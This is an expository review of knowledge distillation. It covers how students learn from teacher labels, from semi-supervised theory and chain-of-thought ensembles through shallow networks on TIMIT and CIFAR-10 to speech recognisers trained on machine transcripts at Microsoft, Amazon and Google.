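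Ben-David, Lu and Pál reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than the 2011 paper in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008). They found that unlabelled examples can't give better guarantees on sample size without very strong assumptions about how labels relate to the data. The perfect teacher is one such assumption. When the assumptions are right, the benefit can be much larger than a saving in labels. *Improvability through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes three settings in which a learner with unlabelled data can solve a problem that no learner can solve from labelled data alone.

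### Distilling a vote over chains of thought

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) extends the idea to models that write out their reasoning. Such a model answers a prompt by producing $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) one after another, each depending on those before it. It is trained on $n$ prompts with the complete correct reasoning, and an answer counts as an error if any of its tokens is wrong.

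Their teacher, like Domingos's, is a bagged ensemble, and its members vote on every token. The members are likely to go wrong at different steps, so most of them are right at any one step. For reasoning 10,000 tokens long and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 21 members. The ensemble's error bound shrinks as $1/n$ and doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, $T$, whereas the error of a single model that fits all the demonstrations can, in the worst case, grow with the logarithm of $T$.

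Running 21 models for every token takes a lot of compute, so a single student learns from reasoning that the ensemble generates for new, unlabelled prompts. The student's error is at most five times the ensemble's, plus a term that shrinks almost as fast as one over the number of new prompts. If the ensemble was trained on $n$ demonstrations of $T$ tokens each, about $n \ln(nT)$ new prompts are enough for the student's error to shrink at the same rate as the ensemble's. For 10,000 demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each, that is roughly 184,000 prompts.

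Urner and colleagues needed unlabelled data in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but Altabaa and colleagues need only $1/\varepsilon$, apart from a logarithmic factor, because they assume that some model in the student's family produces every correct chain of thought. No linear classifier could label all three points on the line correctly. The model that Altabaa and colleagues assume disagrees with the ensemble only where the ensemble errs, so the student's task is nearly as easy as the teacher's was in the three-point example.

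The student therefore has a better worst-case guarantee than a model of the same kind trained only on the demonstrations. The proof assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, and that training always finds the model that best fits the ensemble's answers. The usual training of language models meets the second condition only approximately, and the paper has no experiments.

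### Spending new labels on the teacher

Both guarantees multiply the teacher's error, by two or by five, so reducing that error is worthwhile. A developer who can get a few more true labels could use them to replace some of the teacher's labels in the student's training data, or to train the teacher further.

*Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in models that predict the forces on the atoms in a material, which researchers need to simulate how it behaves. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, calculates these forces accurately but slowly, so its results take the place of human labels. Even a neural network trained on DFT results can be too slow. On one graphics card, the teacher could handle at most 3,840 atoms of alumina, and the student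 about 7.9 million.

They started with a teacher pretrained on other materials and trained it further on DFT forces for ten arrangements of atoms in crystalline alumina. They then chose 60 more arrangements, either from the same crystal or from liquid and amorphous (glassy) alumina. The students trained on all 70, with labels from either the teacher or DFT. On the crystal, the teacher's labels worked almost as well as DFT's. On liquid and amorphous alumina, which the teacher had not seen in this further training, students that used its labels did clearly worse than those that used DFT's.

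Next they ran DFT on ten of the 60 liquid and amorphous arrangements. When they put those ten results directly into the student's training data, its average force error was about 7.5% higher than that of a student trained entirely on DFT labels. When they instead trained the teacher on the ten results and had it relabel all 70 arrangements, the gap fell to 0.2%. The updated teacher also gave better labels to the 50 arrangements without DFT results. A student trained only on the 20 DFT results did worse than the one with the updated teacher, so the teacher's labels were still useful.

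This comparison favours updating the teacher. The ten results doubled the teacher's alumina data and gave it its first liquid and amorphous examples, so it had a lot to gain. A teacher already trained on thousands of varied examples would probably gain much less from ten more.

A common way to decide which inputs a teacher can label safely is to train several teachers and accept their labels where they agree. Dong and colleagues trained four on the same ten crystal arrangements. Under the strictest of three agreement thresholds, fewer than 1% of the accepted crystal arrangements had large errors, but 27.8% of the accepted liquid and amorphous ones did. The four probably made the same mistakes because they had the same starting point and training data.

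Their alternative needs one teacher. It compares the teacher's internal representation of each atom's surroundings with those in its training data, and sends unfamiliar arrangements to DFT for labelling. At first it accepted only five liquid or amorphous arrangements, one of them with a large error. After the teacher had trained on ten of the rejected arrangements, the method accepted many more, 5.9% of which had large errors. Students trained on the accepted labels did about as well as students trained on DFT labels for the same arrangements.

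Dong and colleagues then developed models for three materials, updating the teacher as they went. The final students trained on 12 to 22 times as many arrangements as DFT had labelled. Compared with identical students trained only on the DFT results, they had smaller force errors:

| Material | DFT labels | Student's training set | Cut in force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina | 140 | 2,580 | 47.6% |
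| Yttria-stabilised zirconia | 195 | 4,272 | 21.9% |
| MIL-120(Al), a porous framework | 494 | 6,041 | 18.8% |

In high-temperature simulations, all the directly trained students became unstable, while all the students with teacher labels completed the full run. For alumina, the 140 DFT arrangements all came from crystals, some of them heated or distorted, but the teacher's labels for 380 liquid and amorphous arrangements still cut the student's error on such material by about 16%. Dong and colleagues found that many atoms in the liquid have immediate surroundings like those in the heated or distorted crystals. This suggests that new data can look quite different overall from a teacher's training data and still resemble it in the features the teacher uses.

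### Weighting the teacher's labels

Many developers can't update the teacher because they have only its stored labels. They can still change how much the student learns from each one. Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, give less weight to labels that are likely to be wrong and would distort the student's loss. If the teacher is wrong about an input with probability $p$, the weight is

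$$w = \frac{1}{1 + p\,(D - 1)}, \qquad D = \frac{\text{loss against the wrong label}}{\text{loss against the true label}}$$

Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and the teacher's wrong answer 0.1. The two losses are 0.51 and 2.30, so $D$ is 4.5. If $p$ is 0.3, the average loss without weighting is 1.05, about twice the loss with the true label. The weight of 0.49 brings the average back to 0.51.

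$p$ and $D$ are unknown for an unlabelled photograph, so the method estimates them from a small set of labelled photographs that the teacher has not trained on. It finds the photographs where the teacher and the student were each about as confident as they are on the new one, and averages the results. It also caps the weight at 1, because when both models make the same mistake, $D$ falls below 1 and the formula would otherwise reinforce the error.

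The gains from weighting were small. With 7,500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, weighting raised the student's accuracy from 68.27% to 69.01%. With 5% of the labels in ImageNet, accuracy rose from 38.44% to 38.60%. Recomputing the weights throughout training usually helped more. But the CIFAR-10 method also used 2,000 extra labels to estimate the weights. Those labels would probably have helped more as training data, since ordinary distillation improved by more than four points when the teacher and student had 10,000 labelled images instead of 7,500.

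### Mixing errors into the student's answers

In 2023 much the same team tried the reverse approach, called student-label mixing. Kontonis and colleagues leave the teacher's label alone and add the teacher's typical errors to the student's prediction before comparing the two. For each photograph they estimate $\alpha$, the chance that the teacher's top answer is right, and $k$, the number of top answers among which the true one should be. If the student gives class $j$ a probability of $f_j$, the mixed prediction is

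$$\alpha f_j + (1-\alpha)\frac{1-f_j}{k-1}$$

for the teacher's top $k$ classes and $\alpha f_j$ for the rest. They estimate $\alpha$ from labelled photographs that the teacher has not seen, by fitting a curve that can only rise as the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities widens.

Suppose a photograph shows a fox, but the teacher labels it "cat". The teacher's top three answers are cat, fox and dog, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. In ordinary training, a student that is certain of "fox" would have an infinite loss. After mixing, its prediction is 0.70 for fox and 0.15 each for cat and dog, so the loss is only 1.90. The student can therefore keep a correct answer it learned from other photographs.

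Kontonis and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate student minimises the mixed loss if the teacher's errors are random. Real teachers, however, give the same photograph the same wrong label every time. In the example, a student that copied all the teacher's labels would have a loss of 0.36, while one that was always right would average 0.82. The method therefore depends on the teacher's mistakes being harder to learn than the correct labels.

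Its results were still much better than those of weighting when labels were scarce. All figures are test accuracies in percent:

| Data and share of images labelled | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Weighted distillation | Student-label mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 61.30 | 63.53 | 63.85 | 66.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 35% | 78.63 | 78.63 | 78.93 | 79.22 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 35.97 | 37.94 | 38.63 | 42.72 |
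| CIFAR-100, 35% | 62.05 | 63.47 | 63.58 | 63.98 |
| ImageNet, 5% | 39.48 | 41.67 | 41.67 | 48.10 |
| ImageNet, 30% | 67.85 | 69.12 | 69.16 | 69.07 |

On ImageNet with 5% of the labels, mixing added more than six points, but it used 10,000 labelled images to estimate $\alpha$ and $k$. Judging by how much ordinary distillation improved between 5% and 10% of the labels, training the teacher on those images might have added about two points. The advantage disappears as the teacher improves, because mixing changes nothing when $\alpha$ is 1. The smallest differences in the table mean little, because the team reported each student's best test accuracy at any point in training.

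### Newer corrections

Later work has mostly looked for better ways to decide how far to trust each label. *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (2025) weights examples by their estimated influence on the student. This consistently beat equal weights on images and film reviews with deliberately wrong labels added, although those errors were in the original labels rather than the teacher's. *REDistill* (Neumann, 2026) changes the loss so that an example counts for less when the teacher's prediction for it looks unreliable, even if the teacher's top answer is right.

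*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses true labels to correct the total loss. It trains image generators on pairs of pictures labelled by which is better. People label some pairs and a model labels the rest. A correction term, calculated on the pairs that people labelled, cancels the bias from the model's labels on average, however poor they are. In effect, human labels that contradict the model's get extra weight. Dong and colleagues' replacement labels had no extra weight, which may be one reason they achieved so little. The average is over many possible samples, so a single correction based on few human labels could be far off.

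In simple models, theory can show how much there is to gain. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reviews a 2025 analysis of linear regression in which a well-chosen teacher's labels could beat the true ones when there were fewer examples than parameters, but no teacher's labels could when there were more. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) studies classifiers whose training labels are wrong less than half the time. A first student labels the data for a second, and the final answer combines their predictions. The right combination gets every answer correct in this model, sometimes by extrapolating from the first student's prediction past the second's.

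## Shallow networks trained to copy deep ones

By 2014 the most accurate networks for speech and images were deep, with several layers of hidden units. A shallow network has only one. In theory, a large enough shallow network can approximate any decision boundary, but nobody could train one to match a good deep network. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) used a teacher to investigate why. If a shallow student can copy a deep teacher, good weights for the shallow network exist and ordinary training fails to find them.

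### Training on logits

Ba and Caruana trained the student to reproduce the teacher's logits. Their loss is the squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert g(x_t) - z_t \rVert^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the teacher's list of logits for input $x_t$, $g(x_t)$ is the student's list, and $T$ is the number of inputs. If the teacher is an ensemble, $z_t$ is the average of its members' logits.

In one of their examples, the teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30, so almost all the probability goes to the third class. Suppose the student's logits are 15, 20 and 30. The student then gives the first class about 150 times the probability that the teacher does, but both probabilities are tiny. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit is about 0.0000003, so training on probabilities would hardly change it, whereas the slope of the squared error between the logits is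 5.

Logits of −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities as 10, 20 and 30. Ba and Caruana see the difference as useful information about the teacher, but it has no effect on the teacher's predictions, so a student may waste capacity on reproducing it. Matching logits still worked better in their tests than minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the squared error between probabilities.

### Speech: new labels for the same inputs

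The speech task was to recognise phonemes in TIMIT, a collection of recordings with 462 speakers for training and 24 for testing. For each moment of speech, the networks received 165 milliseconds of sound and scored 183 classes, three for each of 61 phonemes.

Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled speech similar to their training data, so they discarded the labels on the 1.1 million training inputs and had the teacher relabel them. The teacher was an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks. The shallow networks had no convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the input and so can detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

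| Network | Training labels | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | Original | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | Teacher's | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | Original | 23.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | Teacher's | 20.0% |
| Deep, without convolution | Original | 21.9% |
| Deep, with convolution | Original | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine (the teacher) | Original | 18.5% |

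The largest shallow network gives the cleanest comparison because its design and inputs were the same whether it was trained on the original labels or the teacher's. Using the teacher's labels closed about 70% of the gap between the directly trained network and the teacher. Extra hidden units helped with the teacher's labels but not with the original ones, so a lack of capacity can't have held back direct training. With 8,000 hidden units, the student slightly outperformed a non-convolutional deep network with about as many parameters. However, the test set is small and the paper doesn't report the variation between runs, so a difference of 0.3 points means little.

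The students also kept improving as their teachers became more accurate. Ba and Caruana attribute the remaining gap between student and teacher to a lack of unlabelled speech, since the students had to learn from the teacher's outputs on its own training data, which it had probably overfitted.

### Photographs: new labels and new inputs

For images they used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Networks without convolution did very badly on it (one with two hidden layers got 57.8% of test images wrong), so they gave the shallow network one convolutional layer before its 30,000 hidden units. This time they added unlabelled data, the first million pictures from Tiny Images, the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

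The shallow network had an error of 21.8% when trained directly on the original labels. Its error was 15.1% when it copied a single deep network, which had an error of 12.0%, and 14.2% when it copied an ensemble of four, which had an error of 11.0%.

The drop from 21.8% to 14.2% is twice as large as the one on TIMIT, but the directly trained network learned from 50,000 images with true labels, and the student learned from 1.05 million labelled by the teacher. Ba and Caruana don't report how a student did when trained on only the original 50,000 images with the teacher's labels, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the extra images.

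The student may also have been trained on some of the test images. *80 million tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman) describes a collection of 79,302,017 web images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, found an exact copy of every CIFAR-10 image in that collection. Ba and Caruana don't mention removing the test images from the million they took from it.

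If the 10,000 test images are spread evenly through the collection, any given million images would include about 126 of them. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search that also removed near copies, about 24,000 exact and near duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images in all, or roughly 300 per million. Automatic searches can miss some. For a newer test set from the same collection, *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports extremely similar pictures that were far apart by pixel distance and had to be picked out by eye.

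The estimate of 126 assumes that CIFAR-10's test images are spread evenly through Tiny Images, which may not be true. Tiny Images is organised by noun, and the first million images would cover fewer than a thousand nouns if they were taken in that order. Recht and colleagues found that 250 nouns account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10, so the first million could contain no test images or far more than 126.

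Any test images that leaked into the training data would have a limited effect, because the student was trained on the teacher's labels for them, not the true ones. The teacher was wrong on 11% of test images. A student that memorised the teacher's answers to 126 of them would get about four more right than expected, which would lower its measured error by 0.04 points. A leak could explain much of the 7.6-point gain only if the first million images contained a large part of the test set.

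### Does the student need convolution?

Caruana and a larger team returned to CIFAR-10 two years later with a stronger teacher and a fairer comparison. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, used an ensemble of 16 deep convolutional networks that got 93.8% of test images right. They didn't use Tiny Images. Their transfer set consisted of randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured versions of the training images, enough for 160 passes over the data. The directly trained networks also learned from altered images, and an automated search chose the training settings for every network. With 10 million parameters, the accuracies were:

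| Convolutional layers | Original labels | Teacher's labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 91.75% | 92.6% | 0.85 |

The teacher's labels helped in every row, and most when the student had only one convolutional layer. But the gains are much smaller than in 2014, mainly because direct training had improved. The directly trained network in the top row has an error of 15.4%, compared with 14.2% for Ba and Caruana's best student, which had seven times as many parameters and a million extra images. This comparison is rough because the two designs differ in their details, but altering the training images and choosing better settings could apparently provide most of the advantage that copying had in 2014. Ba and Caruana had suggested that better regularisation might close part of the gap.

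Ba and Caruana had also hoped to train students with no convolution at all, by labelling all 80 million images. Urban and colleagues' best student without convolution reached only 74.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for one of the same size with a single convolutional layer. More hidden layers didn't close the gap. Depth mattered too, since a student with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters did slightly better than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million.

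This doesn't prove that such networks lack the capacity. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) cites a fully connected network that reached 78.62% without a teacher, using heavily altered images and a form of pretraining, and narrows the gap further. It also cites researchers who embedded convolutional networks in fully connected ones and found that ordinary training has difficulty reaching the weights that express convolution. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) adds that the same researchers got good performance by training a network under the constraints of a convolutional one for long enough, then removing those constraints and continuing to train. Good weights therefore exist here too, but training with Urban and colleagues' teacher did not reach them.

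### Four reasons why a teacher's labels can be better

The TIMIT experiments used no extra inputs, so the gain must have come from the labels or from how the student learned from them. Ba and Caruana suggest four reasons why a teacher's labels can be better than the labels it was trained on. The examples here are invented.

The teacher may correct mistakes in the labels. Suppose an annotator has labelled one fox as a cat. A teacher trained on 200 correctly labelled foxes will probably call it a fox, so the student never learns from the error. This works only if the teacher hasn't memorised the wrong label and the mistakes are scattered. If annotators had labelled every arctic fox as a cat, the teacher would do the same.

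The teacher may also simplify a pattern that is too intricate for the student to learn. Suppose that cats and foxes photographed at dusk differ only in faint details of the ears, and the data contain very few such photographs. A student trained on the original labels may fit the quirks of each photograph. If the teacher gives all of them a probability near one half, the student has no reason to fit those quirks. This helps only when the student couldn't have learned the difference in the ears anyway. With thousands of dusk photographs, the teacher's vague labels would hide a difference the student could have learned.

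Soft labels carry more information per example than hard labels. An original TIMIT label marks one class out of 183. For a sound between "m" and "n", the teacher gives both classes high scores, so the student learns about both from one example. This helps only if the teacher's scores are roughly right. If the teacher is overconfident, its soft labels are nearly the same as hard ones.

Finally, the original labels may depend on information missing from the network's input. A person transcribing a sentence may know from its meaning that an indistinct sound was an "m". The network receives only 165 milliseconds of sound, so the label seems partly random. A teacher given the same input can only estimate how likely "m" is, and the student can learn that estimate. If the teacher received the whole sentence, its labels would again depend on information the student lacks.

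Ba and Caruana didn't test these reasons separately, but they found that the teacher's labels prevented overfitting. The accuracy of a directly trained network with 8,000 hidden units peaked and then fell, even with dropout (randomly switching off units during training), while the student's accuracy did not fall. Urban and colleagues found that dropout made their students worse, which suggests that the teacher's labels were already preventing overfitting.

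Lanzillotta and colleagues tested whether the softness of the labels is enough to prevent overfitting, whatever the teacher knows. They used label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. On CIFAR-100, smoothing raised accuracy by only about half a point, whether the students had a tenth of the images or all of them. The teacher's labels helped much more in both cases, so the teacher's particular probabilities must matter.

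### The variance argument

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for soft labels. It starts from the premise that the correct label is often uncertain given the input. Suppose 70% of the blurry photographs that look like $x$ show cats and 30% show foxes. These proportions are the true class probabilities, $p^*(x)$.

Let $\ell_k(x)$ be the student's loss on $x$ if the label is $k$. With a hard label $y$, training uses $\ell_y(x)$. With the true probabilities as a soft label, it uses their average:

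$$m(x) = \sum_k p^*_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)$$

Over many examples the two have the same average, so both give an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. Their variances differ, however. By the law of total variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell_y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(m(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(\ell_y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}(m(x))$ reflects which photographs happen to be in the sample, and the other term reflects which label each one got. Soft labels remove the label term, which lowers the variance of the average loss over $N$ examples by $\mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}(\ell_y \mid x)]/N$. This reduction is zero if every input has only one possible label, or if the student's loss on each input is the same for all its possible labels.

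Suppose there are ten of these blurry photographs and two students. One student gives "cat" the correct probability of 70%, and the other gives it 90%. The overconfident student has the higher expected loss, 0.76 against 0.61. But if at most one of the ten photographs shows a fox, which happens about 15% of the time, the overconfident student has the lower loss on the hard labels, and training would favour it. With the true probabilities as labels, the correct student always has the lower loss.

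Menon and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's loss on new data that gets tighter as the variance falls. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that a lower loss isn't the same as higher accuracy, and addresses this with a later result that links a network's error rate to its cross-entropy against the true probabilities.

No real teacher knows the true probabilities. For an imperfect one, with probabilities $p^t$, the expected squared error in the estimated loss is at most

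$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_k p^t_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)\Big) + c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert p^t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert\Big)^2$$

for some constant $c$. More unlabelled data shrinks only the variance term. If the teacher calls the blurry photographs 80% cat, the overconfident student's loss comes out at 0.54 instead of 0.76, no matter how many of them the teacher labels. An estimate from hard true labels is correct on average, and its typical error falls below the teacher's error of 0.22 at about 21 photographs. In this example, then, the teacher is worth using only if the developer has fewer than about 21 true labels for such photographs.

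Results on real data show a similar pattern. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared true labels with a teacher's labels on six small collections of photographs. The teacher's labels gave higher average accuracy on five. On the sixth, Food, which had by far the most training images, accuracy was 75.1% with the teacher's labels and 81.8% with true labels.

The bound also implies that a teacher's usefulness depends on the quality of its probabilities, so its accuracy is a poor guide. Menon and colleagues tested this on artificial data by distorting the true probabilities without changing the most probable class. All these teachers were equally accurate, but students did best with the undistorted probabilities. On CIFAR-100 they compared teachers with 8 to 56 layers. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best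 student. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) likewise reports that students were more accurate when their teachers' probabilities were closer to the true ones.

In Lanzillotta and colleagues' results for photographs of cars, the teacher was right on only 55.0% of new photographs, but students trained on its labels scored 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for students trained on true labels. However, the teacher had been adapted on the same photographs it labelled for the students, so those labels were probably much more than 55% accurate.

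Menon and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher and student train on separate samples. New unlabelled data meets this condition, but Ba and Caruana's TIMIT experiment doesn't, because the two samples overlap. A teacher tends to be overconfident about inputs it trained on, which makes its soft labels for them more like the original hard ones.

### Students that don't match their teachers

On CIFAR-100, students often made different predictions from their teachers, even when both had the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause by ruling out possible explanations one by one.

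Neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of variety in the inputs was the main problem. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement with the teacher by only two or three points. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, ordinary flips and shifts of the training images gave 84.5% agreement on test images, and the best of many other alterations gave 86%. Some of this agreement isn't due to copying, because accurate models agree wherever they are both right. Students of a completely different teacher agreed with the ensemble nearly as often.

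The student did not match the teacher even on its training images. When a smaller network served as both teacher and student, the two agreed on 79% of those images after 300 passes over the data and 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given the student perfect agreement. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement. With only 25% teacher weights, it got stuck in a worse solution. Starting the student from the teacher's original random weights made no difference.

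The success of shallow students on TIMIT proves that good weights exist for those networks, but the failure of students without convolution in Urban and colleagues' tests may only show that training didn't find good weights.

Closer matching brought little extra accuracy on ImageNet, where Stanton and colleagues used one, three or five networks as the teacher for a single network of the same design:

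| Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The student of a single network disagreed with it on 14.5% of images but was half a point more accurate, so it corrected more of the network's mistakes than it added. Copying may improve accuracy by acting as regularisation. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* cites a 2020 analysis in which each round of self-distillation shrinks a model's coefficients further, which can reduce overfitting. With five networks as the teacher, the teacher's accuracy rose by 1.9 points and the student agreed with it more often, but the student gained only 0.3 points. Ba and Caruana's students on TIMIT gained much more from better teachers, perhaps because those students started so far behind their teachers.

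Stanton and colleagues also tested Ba and Caruana's belief that reusing the teacher's training inputs is harmful. They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100, then had them label either that half or the other. Students trained on the new half agreed with their teachers more often on test images, but those trained on the reused half were more accurate, probably because the teachers made far fewer mistakes on images they had been trained on. Students trained on both halves did best on both measures. Ba and Caruana's CIFAR-10 transfer set likewise combined the teacher's training images with new ones.

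High agreement can also be valuable for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence reflects how often it is right. Among the students of ensembles, those that matched their teachers most closely were the best calibrated. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance on reasoning tasks.

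## Speech recognisers trained on machine transcripts

Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled speech to add to TIMIT, but a company with a voice product collects more than it can transcribe by hand. Transcription is slow and expensive because someone has to listen to every recording. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of speech data in the European Union's languages, lists 111 hours of Bulgarian with transcripts and 17,609 hours without. *MOSEL* used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe 441,000 hours of speech in 23 languages. This took about 25,500 hours of graphics-card time, so each card transcribed about 17 hours of speech per hour.

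*Large Scale Distributed Acoustic Modeling With Back-off N-grams* (2013) describes Google's work with 87,000 hours of speech that a recogniser had transcribed with a confidence of at least 0.8. The transcripts were hard labels, and Microsoft tried soft labels a year later.

### Microsoft's small networks

Recognisers then still had the two parts used in Menke's spoken-digit experiment, an acoustic model that classified short slices of sound and a decoder that combined the results into words. Microsoft wanted an acoustic model small enough for a phone. In *Learning Small-Size DNN with Output-Distribution-Based Criteria*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2014) trained a teacher with five hidden layers of 2,048 nodes on 375 hours of transcribed English messages. The student had 512 nodes per layer. Both networks gave a probability to each of about 6,000 senones, which are parts of speech sounds distinguished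 by their neighbouring sounds, and the student learned from all of the teacher's probabilities.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "call me back on Tuesday" and the recogniser writes "call me on Thursday", the error rate is 40%.

| Network | Speech and labels | Word error rate |
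|---|---|---|
| Large (teacher) | 375 hours, human transcripts | 16.32% |
| Small | 375 hours, human transcripts | 19.90% |
| Small | 375 hours, teacher's labels | 19.55% |
| Small | 750 hours, teacher's labels | 19.28% |
| Small | 1,500 hours, teacher's labels | 18.89% |

On the same 375 hours, the teacher's labels cut the small network's error by 0.35 points, and the extra speech cut it by another 0.66. Together they closed just over a quarter of the gap to the teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that a small network can't fit the original labels well because they assign exactly one senone to each slice.

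The researchers describe the fall in error as linear in the amount of speech, but the second doubling of the data added twice as many hours as the first and cut the error only 1.4 times as much. They expected the student to approach its teacher but never surpass it.

A better teacher lowered the student's error much more than extra speech did. Sequence training, which adjusts a network to get whole utterances right instead of single slices, cut the teacher's error from 16.32% to 13.93%. With 750 hours of speech, the student's error then fell from 19.28% to 16.66%. Sequence training also cut the error of the small network trained directly, from 19.90% to 17.16%. With or without sequence training, the student therefore made about 3% fewer errors than the directly trained network.

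Li and colleagues also had the English teacher label 600 hours of German speech. The student learned which English sounds the German ones resembled, and its error rate on English messages was 21.71%. That is surprisingly low for a student that learned from German speech, but higher than the error rate from training directly on the 375 transcribed hours.

### A million hours at Amazon

*Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (Parthasarathi and Strom, 2019) used 7,000 transcribed hours of speech from Amazon's voice assistant and a million untranscribed hours. The teacher had 78 million parameters and could use the sound before and after each slice of audio. The student had 24 million parameters and could use at most three slices of later audio, which suits an assistant that has to respond quickly.

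Developers who trained on machine transcripts had usually run the whole recogniser, including the decoder, and kept only the high-confidence transcripts. Parthasarathi and Strom instead used the teacher's probabilities for 3,183 senones as soft labels, without a decoder or a confidence filter. They reasoned that a well-calibrated teacher would spread its probability across many senones when a slice of audio was unclear, so the label would already reflect the uncertainty.

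Those labels were hard to store. At one slice every 30 milliseconds, a million hours contain 120 billion slices, so the full labels would have come to about 380 trillion numbers. Parthasarathi and Strom kept only the 20 highest logits for each slice, or 2.4 trillion in total, and recorded which senones they belonged to. During training they filled in the missing logits with large negative values, which gave those senones almost no probability. Discarding the other logits did not raise the word error rate.

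The student went through the unlabelled speech once, returning to the 7,000 labelled hours after every 275,000 hours or so. In trials with 100,000 unlabelled hours, a student trained on the teacher's labels alone made 8.8% fewer errors than a network trained directly on the 7,000 hours. Mixing in labelled speech increased the reduction to 10.8%. When the teacher had not had sequence training, its labels alone reduced errors by only 1.0%, and mixing in labelled speech increased this to 6.8%.

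These cuts are relative to a network of the student's design trained on the labelled hours without sequence training. The gain from more speech depends on which runs one compares, since the million-hour run used a faster training program that spread the work over more graphics cards:

| Unlabelled speech | Graphics cards | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 16 | 10.8% |
| 100,000 hours | 64 | 7.8% |
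| 1 million hours | 64 | 13.7% |

Parthasarathi and Strom compare a 13.7% reduction in errors after a million hours of speech with a 10.8% reduction after 100,000 hours. The faster program used for the million hours reduced errors by only 7.8% on the same 100,000 hours, so 7.8% is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the next 900,000 hours added 5.9 percentage points to the reduction. Part of that gain may not be due to the extra speech, because errors stopped falling after about 770,000 hours and fell again when training switched from short pieces of speech to whole utterances.

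In the final test, after both networks had sequence training on the labelled speech, the student made 11.6% fewer errors than the directly trained network. The reduction was 6.7% on the clearest recordings and up to 14.5% on noisy ones. When the device was tested in five places in a room, the reduction was 9.8% in the easiest place and between 16.5% and 22.2% in the others. The gains may be larger in difficult conditions because the 7,000 hours of labelled speech contain too few examples of them. The paper reports only relative reductions and doesn't give the teacher's error rate, so it is unclear how close the student came to matching the teacher.

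More machine-labelled speech seems to keep helping for longer when the teacher is much better than the student. *Conformer-1* (2024) used a model trained on 57,000 hours of transcribed speech to label up to 520,000 more. An offline student, which processes the whole recording before producing a transcript, improved in accuracy by 11.5% overall but gained little beyond 100,000 hours. A real-time student improved by 24.3% and was still gaining past 250,000 hours. The offline student's teacher was probably the same kind of model, which makes this close to self-training, while the real-time student had a teacher stronger than itself.

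### Human and machine transcripts of the same speech

Google later compared the two kinds of label on much more speech than Microsoft had. In *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*, Hwang, Sim and colleagues (2022) trained the same real-time student twice on the same 575,000 hours of speech. Its word error rate on voice searches was 5.9% with the original labels and 5.1% with transcripts from a teacher four times its size. Users preferred the model trained on the teacher's transcripts by 30 votes to 8.

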